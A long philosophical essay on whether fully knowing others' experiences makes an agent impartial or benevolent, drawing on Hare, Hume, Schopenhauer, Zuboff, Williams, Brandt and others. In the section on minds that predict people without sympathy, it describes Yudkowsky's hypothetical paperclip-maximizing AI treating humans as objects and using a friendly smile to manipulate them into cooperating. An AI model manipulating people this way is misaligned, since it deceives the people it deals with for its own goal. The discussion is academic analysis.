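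Hare's dentist example suggests how the egoist might respond. When the woman found out she was the ten o'clock patient, she learned nothing new about the pain, yet she cared about it far more. An egoist can say that people care about pain in this way, and that "it will happen to me" was always part of his reason for caring. Nagel could answer that the discovery changed the woman's feelings, but that there was as much reason to spare the patient before she looked in her diary. That may be true, but an idealized agent who shared her feelings and doubted Nagel's view of reasons would not be mistaken about any detail of the pain.

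Nagel also asked the familiar question, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Most people would resent it as well as dislike it, because they think their pain gives the other person a reason to stop. A consistent egoist has to give up this belief. He can shout at the person drilling upstairs, or offer him money, but he can't think that the man is ignoring a reason to stop. It is harder to stop thinking that other people have reasons to leave one alone than to avoid the word "ought," as Hare's amoralist does, but a person can do it.

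Followers of Hume also doubt this view because they hold that a belief moves someone to act only together with a desire. On their account, a man who accepted that his neighbour's pain gave him a reason to act would do so only if he also cared about acting on reasons. *Nagel's Internalism* raises the related question of whether Nagel's account of altruism implicitly depends on such mental states.

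### If the other person is oneself

The comparison with prudence has an obvious weakness. The woman who learns Italian will speak it in Rome herself, but the man with the drill will never be his neighbour. If Schopenhauer's explanation of compassion is true, it removes this difference.

Following Kant, Schopenhauer thought that space and time belong to the way the world appears to us, not to the world in itself. Things can be many only if they are in different places or at different times. He inferred that the world in itself is not many, and that a single essence, which he called will, is present in everything that lives. In his view, an egoist believes that people really are as separate as they appear. A compassionate person recognizes his own essence in someone else without having to infer it, so the other's suffering moves him to act, much as his own would.

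This argument depends on the premise that individuals are one at bottom, and knowing another's experience does not establish that premise. Marshall's example is a hungry squirrel on a birdfeeder. Ordinary perception presents the squirrel as a separate animal, and on Schopenhauer's view compassion contradicts this. But a complete representation of the squirrel's hunger would be the same whether or not the squirrel and the observer were one. Sandra Shapshay instead reads Schopenhauer as holding that compassion reveals the inherent value of other beings. On that reading too, the compassionate person learns something beyond what the other's experience is like.

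Schopenhauer could not hold that all beings are completely one, because he thought that compassion and egoism are quite different motives. If the man with the drill and his neighbour were the same being, he would be sparing her only out of self-interest. Schopenhauer wrote that we feel the sufferer's pain "as his, and do not imagine that it is ours". Marshall argues that the theory can keep some distinction of this kind, since Schopenhauer also believed that each human being has an individual character that is more than appearance. Schopenhauer's belief in the unity of all beings did not make him a vegetarian, because he thought that animals suffer less from death or work than humans would from doing without meat and animal power.

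Welchman (2014), who thinks Schopenhauer's view can be defended, reports that most commentators, including Cartwright, recommend dropping its metaphysics. Without the metaphysics, the view still describes how compassionate people feel and act, but it no longer identifies a fact that the egoist has failed to notice. Schopenhauer did not expect to convert anyone by argument. He thought that words cannot communicate the intuitive knowledge behind compassion, and that people are born with his three motives in very unequal proportions. A selfish man could therefore agree with everything in his books and still act selfishly.

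### One subject of experience

Arnold Zuboff, an American philosopher, reached a similar conclusion without Kant's theory of space and time. His view, universalism, is that there is exactly one subject of experience, which exists wherever awareness occurs, as Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* explains. The man with the drill would then be the subject of his neighbour's migraine as much as of his own headaches. He doesn't notice this because no memory or nerve connects the two people.

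One of Zuboff's arguments concerns what makes an experience mine. In a passage reproduced in Quotewise's *Arnold Zuboff*, he compares being mine with being red. Many things can share the quality of redness, and he thinks all experience must have the quality of being mine, since nothing without it would count as experience. Zeno Vendler likewise held that when I imagine being someone else, the "I" adds no content of its own. A defender of the ordinary view that there are many persons can accept that every experience is "mine" to whoever has it without concluding that one person has them all, just as every house is "here" to the people inside it even though there are many houses.

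Zuboff's *One self* (1990) adds a statistical argument. Suppose I could have existed only if a particular detailed pattern of genes, memories or experience had occurred. Nature has produced only a tiny proportion of the possible patterns, so it would be an enormous coincidence that mine was among them. If universalism is true, there is no coincidence, because any conscious being would have been me. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose I give universalism a one in a million chance of being true, and that on the ordinary view I had a one in a trillion chance of existing. If my existence counts as evidence, it multiplies the odds on universalism by a trillion, from about a million to one against to about a million to one in favour.

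The calculation works only if I can treat my existence like the result of a lottery. But the winner of a real lottery could have lost and still been around to find out, whereas if I had never been born, I would not have been around to find out anything. Some conscious beings were likely to exist in any case, and each could have made the same argument and been equally amazed. Whether such reasoning is legitimate is a question about probability, and knowing what other people's lives are like would not help to answer it.

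In *I Am You*, Kolak (2004) defends a closely related view, which he calls open individualism. He holds that the borders between us are real but do not separate different persons, and he counts Royce among those who voiced the idea before him. In the chapter *Phenomenological borders* (2004), he writes that this view makes the borders between us less significant and what we have in common more significant. According to the *Open individualism* page of Kris Yotam's wiki, sadistic punishment for revenge makes no sense on this view, since it only causes more suffering that one will experience oneself.

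The one-subject view would give a thoroughly selfish man a reason to be impartial without making him benevolent. He would stop drilling when the noise gave his neighbour a migraine for the same reason that he takes an aspirin. The view might also be harsher than ordinary morality. People are free to put up with a headache of their own for the sake of new shelves, and on the one-subject view a man who gives his neighbour a migraine is making the same sort of trade-off. Kolak, in *Moral borders*, notes that on the ordinary view, calling someone a person already grants her some freedom from interference by others. It is hard to say what that freedom protects her from if there are no others.

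Someone convinced by Zuboff might still not become impartial. He could decide that he had always cared about this body and this stream of memories, and that being the subject of his neighbour's experiences matters less than he would have supposed. Many people neglect their own old age without doubting that they will be the ones to live through it. So the argument also needs a premise about reasons, that a person should care equally about all the experiences he is the subject of.

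### Pearce on superintelligence and empathy

The British philosopher David Pearce has applied the idea of equal reality to minds far more capable than ours. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), an excerpt from his chapter *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he argues that a "full-spectrum" superintelligence, one that could take up other subjects' points of view as well as solve problems, would be benevolent. He grants that benevolence and intelligence seem unrelated at first, and that the idea of a malevolent God or a callously indifferent superintelligence doesn't seem incoherent.

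*Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (Qualia Computing, 2016) quotes Pearce's argument that a superintelligence would understand that other subjects of experience are as real as itself, because failing to understand this is a fundamental form of ignorance and a superintelligence is by definition not ignorant. Pearce links this understanding to behaviour through mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see somebody else being touched feel the touch on their own bodies. He claims that a person with this condition cannot act in a hostile way towards another sentient being, and he expects a full-spectrum superintelligence to have a generalized form of the condition.

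The argument depends on the comparison with synaesthesia, because the bully shows that a person can know that others are real and still be hostile. Pearce claims much more about synaesthetes than that they feel what they see. If seeing his neighbour's migraine gave the man with the drill one too, he would have a motive to stop drilling, but he would also have a motive to look away or to hope that she moved house. Royce's complaint about pity applies here too. A being that could never look away might want there to be no suffering anywhere, but it could want this for its own comfort, and it might not much mind whether it cured the sufferers or got rid of them.

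Pearce doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to go on existing in our current form. Its concern would extend to every sentient creature, including the ones we eat. He also excludes what he calls "savant minds" and "insentient malware systems" from full-spectrum superintelligence, so a machine that was brilliant at engineering but had no experiences would not be a counterexample to his view.

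In a fuller statement of his assumption elsewhere, Pearce supposed that a full-spectrum superintelligence could access all possible first-person perspectives, weigh them impartially and act accordingly. He acknowledged that much of this was contestable. Access to every perspective would give the superintelligence full representation, the first of the four steps from knowledge to impartial benevolence. Pearce assumes the fourth step in this version, because he includes impartial weighing in what he supposes the superintelligence could do.

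## The view that knowledge moves only those already disposed to care

Followers of the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) would say that Pearce had to assume impartial weighing because access to other people's perspectives could never produce it. On their view, how people respond to learning about someone else's pain depends on what they already want. Two people can learn the same thing about a migraine and do opposite things without either making a mistake.

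### Why facts alone do not supply a desire

A belief can be wrong in a way that a desire can't. If a man believes that the hardware shop is open when it is shut, his belief is false and he should change it. If he wants the shop to be open and it is shut, he is only disappointed. Hare made much the same distinction between kinds of speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a false statement is itself at fault, but when someone disobeys a command, the fault is in their action. He grouped desires and intentions with commands.

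Humeans conclude that accurate beliefs don't necessarily give a person new desires. Suppose a man who is using a drill learns everything about his neighbour's migraine. On their view, this knowledge will make him stop only if he has a desire that it bears on, such as wanting her not to suffer or wanting her to keep taking in his parcels.

Knowledge of suffering often seems to move people by itself. Humeans explain this by saying that nearly everyone cares a little about nearly everyone else, so we don't notice that the caring is also needed. We notice it when people care about different things. Suppose a neighbour has a migraine. Her husband learns how bad it is and fetches a cold cloth, while a colleague who wants her job learns the same thing and schedules an early meeting. The obvious explanation is that they have different desires.

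Hume thought that a passion could be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when a man fears a burglar who isn't there, or it may lead someone to choose means that won't achieve what he wants. A man who doesn't care about his neighbour's migraine need not be making either mistake. On this view, reason favours neither selfishness nor self-sacrifice. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness.

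Hume also did not think that love had to bring kindness. In *Of compassion*, he describes the desire for the happiness of people we love, or the misery of people we hate, as "an arbitrary and original instinct". Human beings happen not to wish misery on those they love, but just before this passage Hume had said that he saw no contradiction in a creature that did.

The Humean position can become too easy to defend. Whenever somebody starts to care after learning about a stranger's pain, a Humean can say that person was already disposed to care. But if every agent capable of picturing pain had this disposition, Hare's side could accept the Humean account and give up very little of its own view. So the Humean needs to describe agents who know everything about another person's suffering and still don't want to relieve it.

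### How another person's feeling becomes one's own

Hume had his own explanation of why other people's feelings affect us. He divided the contents of the mind into impressions, such as pain or anger as we feel them, and ideas, which are fainter copies of impressions. An idea of anger differs from anger only in force and liveliness, so it becomes anger if something makes it lively enough. He called this process sympathy, and did not use the word to mean pity.

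In *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume explains how one person comes to feel what another feels. Suppose that a woman's brother visits her after a funeral, and she infers from his face and voice that he is grieving. At first she has only an idea of his grief and does not feel it herself. But she is always vividly aware of herself, and some of this vividness passes to whatever she connects with herself. Her brother is like her, related to her and close by, so the idea of his grief becomes lively enough to turn into grief. Hume thought that this usually happens too fast for people to notice.

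Since the extra liveliness comes from a connection with oneself, sympathy is partial from the start. Hume wrote that other people's sentiments have "little influence, when far remov'd from us". He gave the example of men from good families who lose their money and go to live among strangers. Their relations despise them from a distance, and their new neighbours treat them as poor. The contempt hurts less than it did at home because it no longer comes from people who are both related to them and nearby. Such a man may know exactly what his cousins think of him, but he has moved away so that he will feel it less.

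If an idealized agent represented everybody's feelings at full strength, distance would no longer weaken them, and he might feel a stranger's grief as sharply as his brother's. That would remove one cause of partiality, but only because whoever defined the agent specified full strength. Hume's man among strangers already has the facts, and learning more of them would not make him represent the strangers' feelings at full strength.

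### How another person's pain can please

Sympathy competes with what Hume, in *Of malice and envy*, called comparison. He gave the example of a man who warms one hand, cools the other and puts both into the same water, which feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. Hume thought people judge their own lives in this way too. Somebody else's misery gives us "a more lively idea of our happiness", which pleases us, while somebody else's happiness makes us feel worse off. Hume called this "a kind of pity reverst".

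He defined malice as an unprovoked desire to harm someone for the sake of this pleasure. A malicious man needs to know that the other person is suffering, since otherwise he has nothing to compare himself with. Learning more about the suffering may therefore increase his pleasure.

Closeness strengthens both sympathy and comparison, so it doesn't determine which will be stronger. Hume observed that a common soldier envies his sergeant more than his general, and that a poet is not apt to envy a philosopher. If a woman's colleague fails to get a promotion, working at the next desk and having wanted the same promotion make it easy for her to feel his disappointment, but also easy to enjoy it.

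Hume thought that whether another person's suffering pleases us or moves us to compassion depends on how lively our idea of it is. In *Of greatness of mind*, he imagines himself safe on land, trying to enjoy his safety by thinking of sailors in a storm. Merely thinking of them does little for him. If he stood on the shore and saw a ship tossing in the distance, the contrast would please him more. Then he supposes that the storm drives the ship so close that he can see the horror on the sailors' faces, hear their cries and watch friends embrace as they prepare to drown. He claims that nobody is savage enough to enjoy this, and that anyone watching would feel only compassion.

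Hume's shipwreck example unexpectedly supports Hare's side. If Hume is right, people enjoy others' suffering only while they picture it with moderate vividness, and a person who fully represented it would feel compassion. But Hume was making a claim about human psychology, and his account of reason allows for a creature that would fully represent the suffering and remain unmoved. He was probably too optimistic even about human beings, since people used to arrive early at public executions to get a place near the front, where they could see the prisoner's face.

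### An indifferent man, an egoist and a sadist

The indifferent man is aware of every detail of his neighbour's migraine and bears her no ill will, but he switches on his drill anyway. He would drill just as readily if drilling cured migraines. He fits Hume's remark that the mere idea of someone else's sentiment "wou'd never alone be able to affect us".

Many people will find it hard to believe that someone could fully know others' experiences and remain indifferent. Ordinary indifference is poor evidence that such a person is possible, since most people who ignore a neighbour's headache haven't thought about it much. Williams suggests something similar in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), where he says that insight into others' feelings is one thing that distinguishes cruel people from brutal or indifferent ones. The fully informed indifferent person would share the cruel person's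 insight, so he would be stranger than the callous people we meet.

Unlike the indifferent man, an egoist has a principle. In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick defines him as someone who "regards quantity of consequent pleasure and pain to himself as alone important" when choosing what to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing the shelves tonight would give him 10 units of pleasure, that his neighbour's annoyance would cause him 3 units of pain, and that her migraine is 40 units of pain for her. He subtracts 3 from 10 and drills. He leaves out the 40, although he knows how much pain she feels better than anyone except her.

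Vivid knowledge can still change his mind. If picturing the migraine distresses him by 8 units, drilling leaves him worse off by 1, so he stops. But he stops only because of his own distress, and a pill that made the picture less vivid would have served him just as well.

Sidgwick saw a way to argue with some egoists. If a man says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, and not only for him, he has to explain why an equal amount of someone else's happiness isn't equally good. But if he says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, Sidgwick could find no argument that would make him a utilitarian. This troubled Sidgwick, who was a utilitarian himself and ended his book unable to show that egoism was less reasonable. He thought each person has a special concern with his own life because he really is a separate individual. An egoist can know what everybody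 else's life is like without giving up that concern.

Williams argues in his book that a cruel person understands other people's feelings in much the same way as a sympathetic person does. Someone who wants to humiliate a colleague needs to know what she is ashamed of, and so does someone who wants to avoid embarrassing her.

According to Williams, the cruel person has no preference for helping at all, not even one that his enjoyment of the suffering outweighs. Suppose a torturer becomes bored. If he had wanted to help all along but had enjoyed the suffering more, he should now want to free the victim. It is at least as easy to imagine that he goes home to dinner and leaves the victim locked up, as Williams's view allows.

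Williams also describes a humane person who sees somebody trapped in a fire. The person knows that the victim wants help and that he would want help himself in that situation, and he has a preference now for being helped in such situations. He also wants to help the victim. Williams attributes this last desire to the person's humane disposition, which is triggered by the facts about the victim. Hare would have to explain that disposition as a readiness to give transferred preferences their proper weight.

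The cruel man is a weaker objection to Hare's principle of conditional reflection than he first appears, because he could accept the second of the four steps and refuse the third, like the torturer who would hate to be in his victim's place. But he is a direct counterexample to the claim that full knowledge of others produces benevolence. Experiments on psychopathy are relevant to whether real cruel people understand others this well.

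### What Firth and Brandt added to knowledge

Philosophers who define what is right or rational by an idealized judge have to decide which traits to give the judge. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, Firth (1951) gave his observer knowledge of all the facts, disinterestedness (a lack of particular interests), and a trait that the encyclopedia article *Ideal observer theory* lists as "omnipercipience". An omnipercipient observer can imagine everything, including every person's migraine, as vividly as if it were perceiving it. Firth listed disinterestedness separately, which suggests that he did not expect even vivid knowledge to remove partiality, though he may have thought it followed from the other traits and listed it just to be safe.

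Williams objects that impartiality alone gives an ideal observer no reason to choose anything. Unless it also has a benevolent motive, it "might as well choose to frustrate as many preferences as possible". Williams contrasts this with another kind of ideal observer, which is benevolent by definition and takes on everyone's preferences as its own. Hare said his own model is equivalent to this second kind.

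Firth has a partial answer. His ideal observer has no interests in particular people, such as a wish for its own brother to win, but it can still have a general wish that people not suffer. Firth also made the observer normal in other respects, and normal people usually have that wish. But then the observer's benevolence comes from normal human psychology, as a Humean would expect.

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, used a different test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He asked which of a person's desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they could make a difference. Nobody praises him, scolds him or offers him a reward. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. For example,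 a man who has dreaded dogs since one bit him at age three would probably lose his dread if he repeatedly pictured how seldom dogs bite, so the dread is irrational in Brandt's sense.

Brandt thought that children start to find other people's distress unpleasant very early, and he expected the resulting benevolence to survive repeated reflection on the facts, though some selfishness would not. A landlord who leaves the heating off because he thinks his tenants are used to the cold might change if he kept picturing how cold they are. But it is hard to see how this would change a landlord who has no such illusion and no concern for his tenants. When Brandt asked which moral code fully rational people would support, he considered selfish people as well as benevolent ones.

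The process could also make people less kind. If a woman is generous only because she believes that generous people always get their money back, she will stop being generous when she learns that they don't. Repeated exposure can also dull compassion. A nurse on her thousandth shift may know more about pain than she did on her first but feel less when she sees it. Brandt's test counts whatever happens to a desire under repeated exposure, so he would have to call her original compassion irrational if it faded this way, and few people would agree.

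### Minds that predict people without feeling with them

Firth and Brandt both began with human beings and improved them. In *Sympathetic Minds*, an essay of 2009, Yudkowsky describes minds that have never worked as ours do. He uses "empathy" for a way of predicting other people. A human brain is too complicated for anyone to work out from scratch, so a person uses his own brain as a model and makes it behave like the other one. By "sympathy" he means something further, such as wincing when someone else winces. (Hume's sympathy is closer to this than to prediction.)

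Yudkowsky offers a guess about why humans both copy other minds to predict them and share their feelings. An animal that feels pleasure when its relatives are pleased will help them in many ways, which helps spread the genes they share. The same tendency makes it a good friend to its allies. Our ancestors' brains already copied other minds to predict them, so sharing the feelings took only a small change. He thinks humans probably feel sympathy by default, though they can turn it off for enemies.

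An artificial mind could predict people without imagining itself in their place. Yudkowsky's example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which still has to deal with humans to get them. It can treat a human as one more complicated object and work out which actions, perhaps including a friendly smile, will make him cooperate. To imagine how such a machine regards people, Yudkowsky suggests thinking of oneself as a woodsaw with levers, some of which produce coins while others might fire a bullet.

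This thought experiment concerns one kind of design and doesn't show that every artificial mind would be like this. But it weakens the argument from human experience that better understanding always brings more feeling. Most of us can't understand another person well without feeling something for them, but if Yudkowsky is right, that is because of how human brains evolved, and a mind that predicted people better than we do might feel nothing for them.

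The paperclip machine is a weaker example of a mind that has full experiential knowledge. It could predict every word that a migraine sufferer will say and still not know what a migraine is like, as Mary could predict what people would say about tomatoes before she left her black-and-white room. Yudkowsky himself doubts that a machine built so differently from a human could feel what a human feels. He also suggests that an AI could run a copy of a mind like ours, separate from its own. The copy might then have the migraine while the machine read off the results, and it is doubtful that the machine would know what the pain was like.

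### The reply that such agents do not fully know

Hare's defenders can give a similar reply about the indifferent man and the sadist. Hare thought that suffering includes a motive to end it, so the indifferent man may have pictured the throbbing and the nausea but left out that motive. The sadist may be like Hume's spectator on the shore, who sees enough of the suffering to enjoy it but perhaps could not go on enjoying it if he imagined it at full strength. A bully can know exactly which remark will hurt without any representation of how much it hurts.

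This reply matters for agents who lack the right conditional preferences, because Hare's principle implies that such agents can't exist. Hare does not need it against an egoist who has those preferences but makes no moral judgments.

Hare limited his principle to the sense of "know" that moral thinking demands. Williams answers that moral thinking "demands no sense of 'know' except knowledge", and that any knowledge it can use can also be used against it. He thinks the kind person and the cruel person both know how it is for the victim, in the only sense of "know" there is. A defender of Hare has to say that the cruel person's knowledge is incomplete. Whether he can say this without assuming what he wants to prove depends on whether fully representing a wish means picturing it accurately or having it oneself.

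## Whether representing a preference means having it

Conditional reflection requires anyone who fully knows what he would want in a hypothetical situation to want the same thing for that situation now, and just as strongly. He may also have other wishes about the situation that outweigh this one. A critic can therefore refute the principle by describing someone who has this knowledge but lacks the matching wish or has a weaker one.

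### Wishes a person would not stand by

Rabinowicz's would-be sadist looks like such a person. A kind man knows that if he had a sadist's character he would want to hurt people, yet he doesn't want anyone to get hurt in that case. A defender of Hare can reply that the kind man acquires a wish for cruelty, but that his horror of cruelty outweighs it. This is consistent with the principle but hard to believe. When a person acts against one of his wishes, he usually still feels it in some way. A man who cancels a beach holiday to look after his mother may still check the weather at the coast. But the kind man isn't even slightly sorry that his sadistic self wouldn't get what he wanted.

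The reply also makes it harder to exclude some preferences from moral thinking. Rønnow-Rasmussen mentions that John Harsanyi, an economist and utilitarian, wanted to exclude "antisocial" ones such as sadism, envy and resentment. But if fully knowing a sadist made everyone share his wish, people could exclude it only by ignoring a wish of their own.

Rønnow-Rasmussen gives a more ordinary case, his own smoking. He knows from experience that about an hour after one cigarette he will want another, and he would prefer now to have the willpower to resist. He uses the case only to distinguish preferences about the present from preferences about later times, but it also counts somewhat against Hare's view. Hardly anyone knows a stranger's wish as well as a smoker knows his next craving, and the smoker will have that craving himself, yet he still wants to resist it. The case isn't decisive, because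 a smoker, unlike the kind man, may well feel both wishes at once.

Hare answered conflicts of this sort with a requirement of prudence. He thought that a prudent person has an overriding preference now for satisfying, as far as possible, the wishes he has at each time about that same time. The craving would then count at its full strength, and the smoker should resist only if smoking would frustrate stronger wishes, such as his wish at sixty to climb the stairs without wheezing. The philosopher Ingmar Persson objected that a later wish may come from having less in mind. Suppose a man gives his keys to a friend before his first drink, knowing that after four he will want to drive home because he will no longer be thinking about the risk. It would be strange if prudence required him to side with that later wish.

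### Which preferences to reflect

Hare could exclude the drinker's wish because he adopted Brandt's test and gave weight only to wishes that would survive exposure to logic and the facts. But a sadist's wish might well survive, since a sadist can have his facts right. In a passage that Rønnow-Rasmussen quotes, Hare says that strange preferences that pass the test deserve equal weight because, "however bizarre, they are important to the people who have them".

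The test weakens the link between knowing another person's mind and sharing his wishes. Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses Peter Sandøe's example of people in Denmark who refuse to give blood for fear of getting AIDS. If such a man knew how Danish clinics take blood, he would stop refusing for that reason, but he may be incapable of taking this in. Someone who fully represents his state of mind will find fear and refusal, not the calm willingness he would have if he understood. She can work out what he would then want only from what she knows about blood donation. Brandt pointed out that Hare's argument needs a conditional preference that matches the other person's ideal preference, not his actual one, but no amount of insight into the man's experience would give her such a preference.

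Rønnow-Rasmussen suggests a version of the test that human beings could use, in which we attend only to desires that would probably survive if the other person made full use of *our* well-supported beliefs. If a friend wants to spend the winter in southern Sweden only because he hopes to ski, and we know that it seldom snows there, we can discount his wish.

The same thought applies to values. Suppose a woman considers what she would prescribe if she were a certain man who supports executions. Suppose first that he supports them because of a false belief, such as that they deter murderers. She knows that in his place she would prescribe executions too, but she thinks she would be making a mistake. It would be odd if this knowledge required her to prescribe them now, even just for the case in which she is that man. Now suppose he has his facts right but supports executions because of a value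 she rejects, such as that murderers deserve to die whether or not it does anyone any good. She again thinks that in his place she would be wrong, so she has as much reason to set his verdict aside as before.

Hare's test already excludes verdicts that rest on false beliefs. Daskal restricts the principle further, to what a person takes to be her "evaluatively informed" tendencies to prescribe, so a verdict that rests on what she regards as a mistaken value doesn't bind her. This restriction covers prescriptions, and Daskal is less sure what to say about mere preferences. A woman can reject her own verdict about executions as mistaken, but it is less clear that anyone can reject a preference in this way. Hare thought nobody can, and he treated preferences and prescriptions alike because he took a prescription to express a preference.

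A person may be able to judge what somebody ought to do without wanting it to happen. In *‘Objective Prescriptions’, A Possible ‘Patch’ for Universal Prescriptivism*, the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel imagines a woman competing for a job. She tells a friend that her rival certainly ought to take it, since the rival will never get a better one, but that she hopes the rival turns it down. She means both remarks, and her friend would have no trouble understanding her.

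### How much impartiality the restricted principle leaves

If what the agent has to reflect depends on his own values, so does how impartial he becomes. But the man with the drill will struggle to find fault with his neighbour's wish for her migraine to stop. She has no false belief about the pain, and he can agree that it is bad without rejecting any of his own values. So the restriction doesn't excuse him from having the matching conditional preference.

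Some people can even fare better under the restricted principle than under the original. Daskal mentions people who fail to recognize their own worth, perhaps because of how others have conditioned them. A servant might have been taught from childhood that her tiredness doesn't matter, and so hardly mind working until midnight. If I reflected her actual attitude, I would hardly mind it either. On Daskal's version, I may have to reflect the attitude she would have if she valued herself properly, and give her rest more weight than she does.

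A fanatic can also use this restriction. A man who burns heretics knows that he would want to escape if he were a heretic. But he thinks this wish mistakenly values the body's safety above the soul's, so he can exclude it, which Hare's unrestricted principle was meant to prevent. If we insist that he judge his own wishes by the same standard, he must also disregard the wish to escape that he would have if he became a heretic, but he is a fanatic because he already accepts this.

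Daskal says that his argument is less ambitious than Hare's and doesn't establish utilitarian conclusions by itself. He thinks it still puts important limits on moral judgments and can support a retort that Harsanyi and Gibbard rely on. When somebody complains that a social arrangement treats him badly, the retort is that he would have agreed to it. Under the restriction, two idealized agents who know everyone equally well but start with different values can reflect different preferences and end up wanting different things.

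### The argument from bets

One might still try to show that violating conditional reflection is irrational whatever a person's values, using a principle about beliefs as a model. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that if I know how confident I would be of something in some situation, I should now be equally confident of it on the supposition that the situation arises. His Dutch book argument for this rule is that a bookmaker could sell anyone who breaks it a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

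Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna thinks there is an even chance that on Saturday morning she will be 80 per cent confident of rain on Sunday. On the supposition that she will be that confident, she is now only 50 per cent confident of rain. A bookmaker can exploit the difference in three steps:

1. Today he buys from her, for £5, a ticket that pays £10 if it rains on Sunday. They agree to cancel the sale if she is not 80 per cent confident on Saturday. Anna thinks the price is fair.
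2. If she is 80 per cent confident on Saturday, he sells her an identical ticket for £8, which she now thinks is fair. Whatever the weather does, the two tickets cancel out, and she has lost £3.
3. To make money in the other case too, he gets her to bet £1 today, at even odds, that she will be 80 per cent confident on Saturday. She now loses £2 if she is and £1 if she isn't.

The last step works only because Anna thinks she might turn out to be that confident. If she were certain that she wouldn't, she would refuse the £1 bet, and the bookmaker could no longer guarantee a profit.

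Rabinowicz once suggested that a similar argument might support conditional reflection for preferences, but later explained why it can't in the cases that Hare needed. The man with the drill could get a migraine himself one day. If the price he now puts on quiet in that event differs from the price he would put on it then, a bookmaker may be able to profit. But there is no chance that he will ever occupy exactly his neighbour's position, with her body and her character, so a bookmaker can't profit from his preferences about that case, whatever they are.

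The betting argument isn't entirely convincing even when the situation could arise. The man who expects to want to drive home after four drinks may also expect to be sure then that he can drive safely. He would be foolish to adopt that confidence now to protect himself from bookmakers, because he could instead leave his wallet with the friend who has his keys.

Rabinowicz offers another basis for conditional reflection, which he thinks expresses self-concern, the basic attitude of caring about oneself that a well-integrated person has. Self-concern extends to situations that may never arise, which is why a man might dislike the thought of having been born in a famine. But it does not obviously extend to being somebody else. If the man supposes that he is his neighbour, with none of his own memories or traits, he may no longer be thinking about the person his self-concern is about. One could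 say that "I" stands for a bare point of view that anyone's experiences could fill, but it is doubtful that anybody's self-concern is about such a point of view.

### Doubts about the prescriptive "I"

Hare would reply that the man can't call the person in the imagined situation "I" without already caring what happens to him. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that this doesn't fit Hare's own account of prescribing, and the objection is especially strong for suppositions. As Rønnow-Rasmussen reads him, Hare held that to prescribe is to tell somebody to make something the case. Someone who says "Be quiet" is doing this, but someone who says "If I were in her place, I would want quiet" isn't telling anyone to do anything.

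Hare had conceded a similar point about the word "good". The philosopher John Searle pointed out that people commend a knife when they say "This is a good knife", but not when they say "If this is a good knife, it will cut the rope." Hare agreed that the second speaker commends nothing. He thought the commending was only "in the offing", and that the meaning of "good" in the conditional depends on its meaning in the plain statement. By the same reasoning, a speaker who uses "I" in a supposition about being someone else shouldn't be prescribing anything, but Hare's argument requires that the speaker is. Rønnow-Rasmussen concludes that Hare has not shown why conditional reflection is a conceptual truth.

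Hare might have meant only that people use "I" correctly when they have a certain motive. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers with an idea he credits to Persson. If "I" has a descriptive part and a prescriptive part, we can keep only the descriptive one. The man with the drill could then use a new word, say "ego", that refers to the same person as "I" but implies no concern for him. He could suppose that ego is in the neighbour's place, and imagine all of it, without acquiring any wish.

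Hare had made this move himself. When other philosophers claimed that certain descriptive words commit a speaker to an attitude, he replied that people can always start using such a word purely descriptively. He would have to explain why they can't do this with "I". Perhaps he could say that a person who thought of himself only as "ego" would soon get hurt, for example by walking in front of a bus. That would be a good reason to have self-concern, but it wouldn't show that people without it know any less.

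Sobel also denies that the meanings of "ought" and "I" make Hare's premises true. This matters because Hare claimed in *Sorting Out Ethics* (1997) that moral judgments can be objective, in the sense that any rational thinker who has the non-moral facts must agree to them. He based this claim on his argument that archangels never disagree about what someone ought to do, which he thought he had proved. If the argument about "I" fails, two archangels who know the same people equally well might still give them opposite advice.

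### Preferences that nobody feels

A. W. Price, who wrote the entry on Hare in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is another critic of the prescriptive "I". He also points out that many preferences are not felt at all. A woman may have wanted for thirty years to have her family bury her in the village where she was born, yet feel nothing about it on a typical day. Someone who represented her experience on such a day would not learn that she had this preference.

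Hare did not think that a preference has to be felt. In 1963 he had suggested using "desire" for any felt disposition to act, but Rønnow-Rasmussen finds no trace of this restriction to felt dispositions in his later work. Hare came to explain the strength of a desire by what a person does. On this view, when two desires conflict, the person acts on the more intense one. Rønnow-Rasmussen agrees that feelings are a poor guide to a desire's strength. He sometimes notices symptoms of worry that seem to go with some of his desires, but he isn't convinced they show how strong those desires are.

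Vivid experience may not give an agent preferences of the right strength, because how strongly people feel can differ from how strongly they prefer something. Suppose one woman talks calmly about keeping her family's farm but would give up her savings to do it. Another is in tears about a lost umbrella but would not pay five pounds to get it back. An agent who took on their feelings would care too much about the umbrella. To match their preferences, he would have to be ready to make the same choices on their behalf. He could learn those choices from a list, but it is hard to see why reading it would make him ready to make them.

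Mane Hajdin used the distinction between wishes and feelings to defend Hare. He considered a man who wants other people not to engage in homosexual acts, even if he never finds out about them. Hare's method requires imagining what it is like for this man to have his wish satisfied and what it is like to have it frustrated. Since he can't tell the difference, this means imagining the same thing twice. Hajdin concluded that the method itself leaves such wishes out, so Hare needn't exclude them by a separate rule.

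Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects this, because Hare's principle applies as soon as the man has the wish, whether or not he ever feels its frustration. That seems right as an account of Hare. But Hajdin's argument shows how much the result depends on what the agent represents. An agent who represents only what the man's life is like from the inside has no reason to prefer that the neighbours abstain, while one who also represents the man's wishes acquires the man's intolerance, if conditional reflection is true.

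### Two senses of full representation

Hare thought that a person can say the right words about somebody else's situation without really thinking about it. In a remark that Rønnow-Rasmussen quotes, he imagines someone who says "I shall be desiring not to be being whipped". Hare thinks this person isn't truly picturing the whipping if he has no wish to avoid it in that situation.

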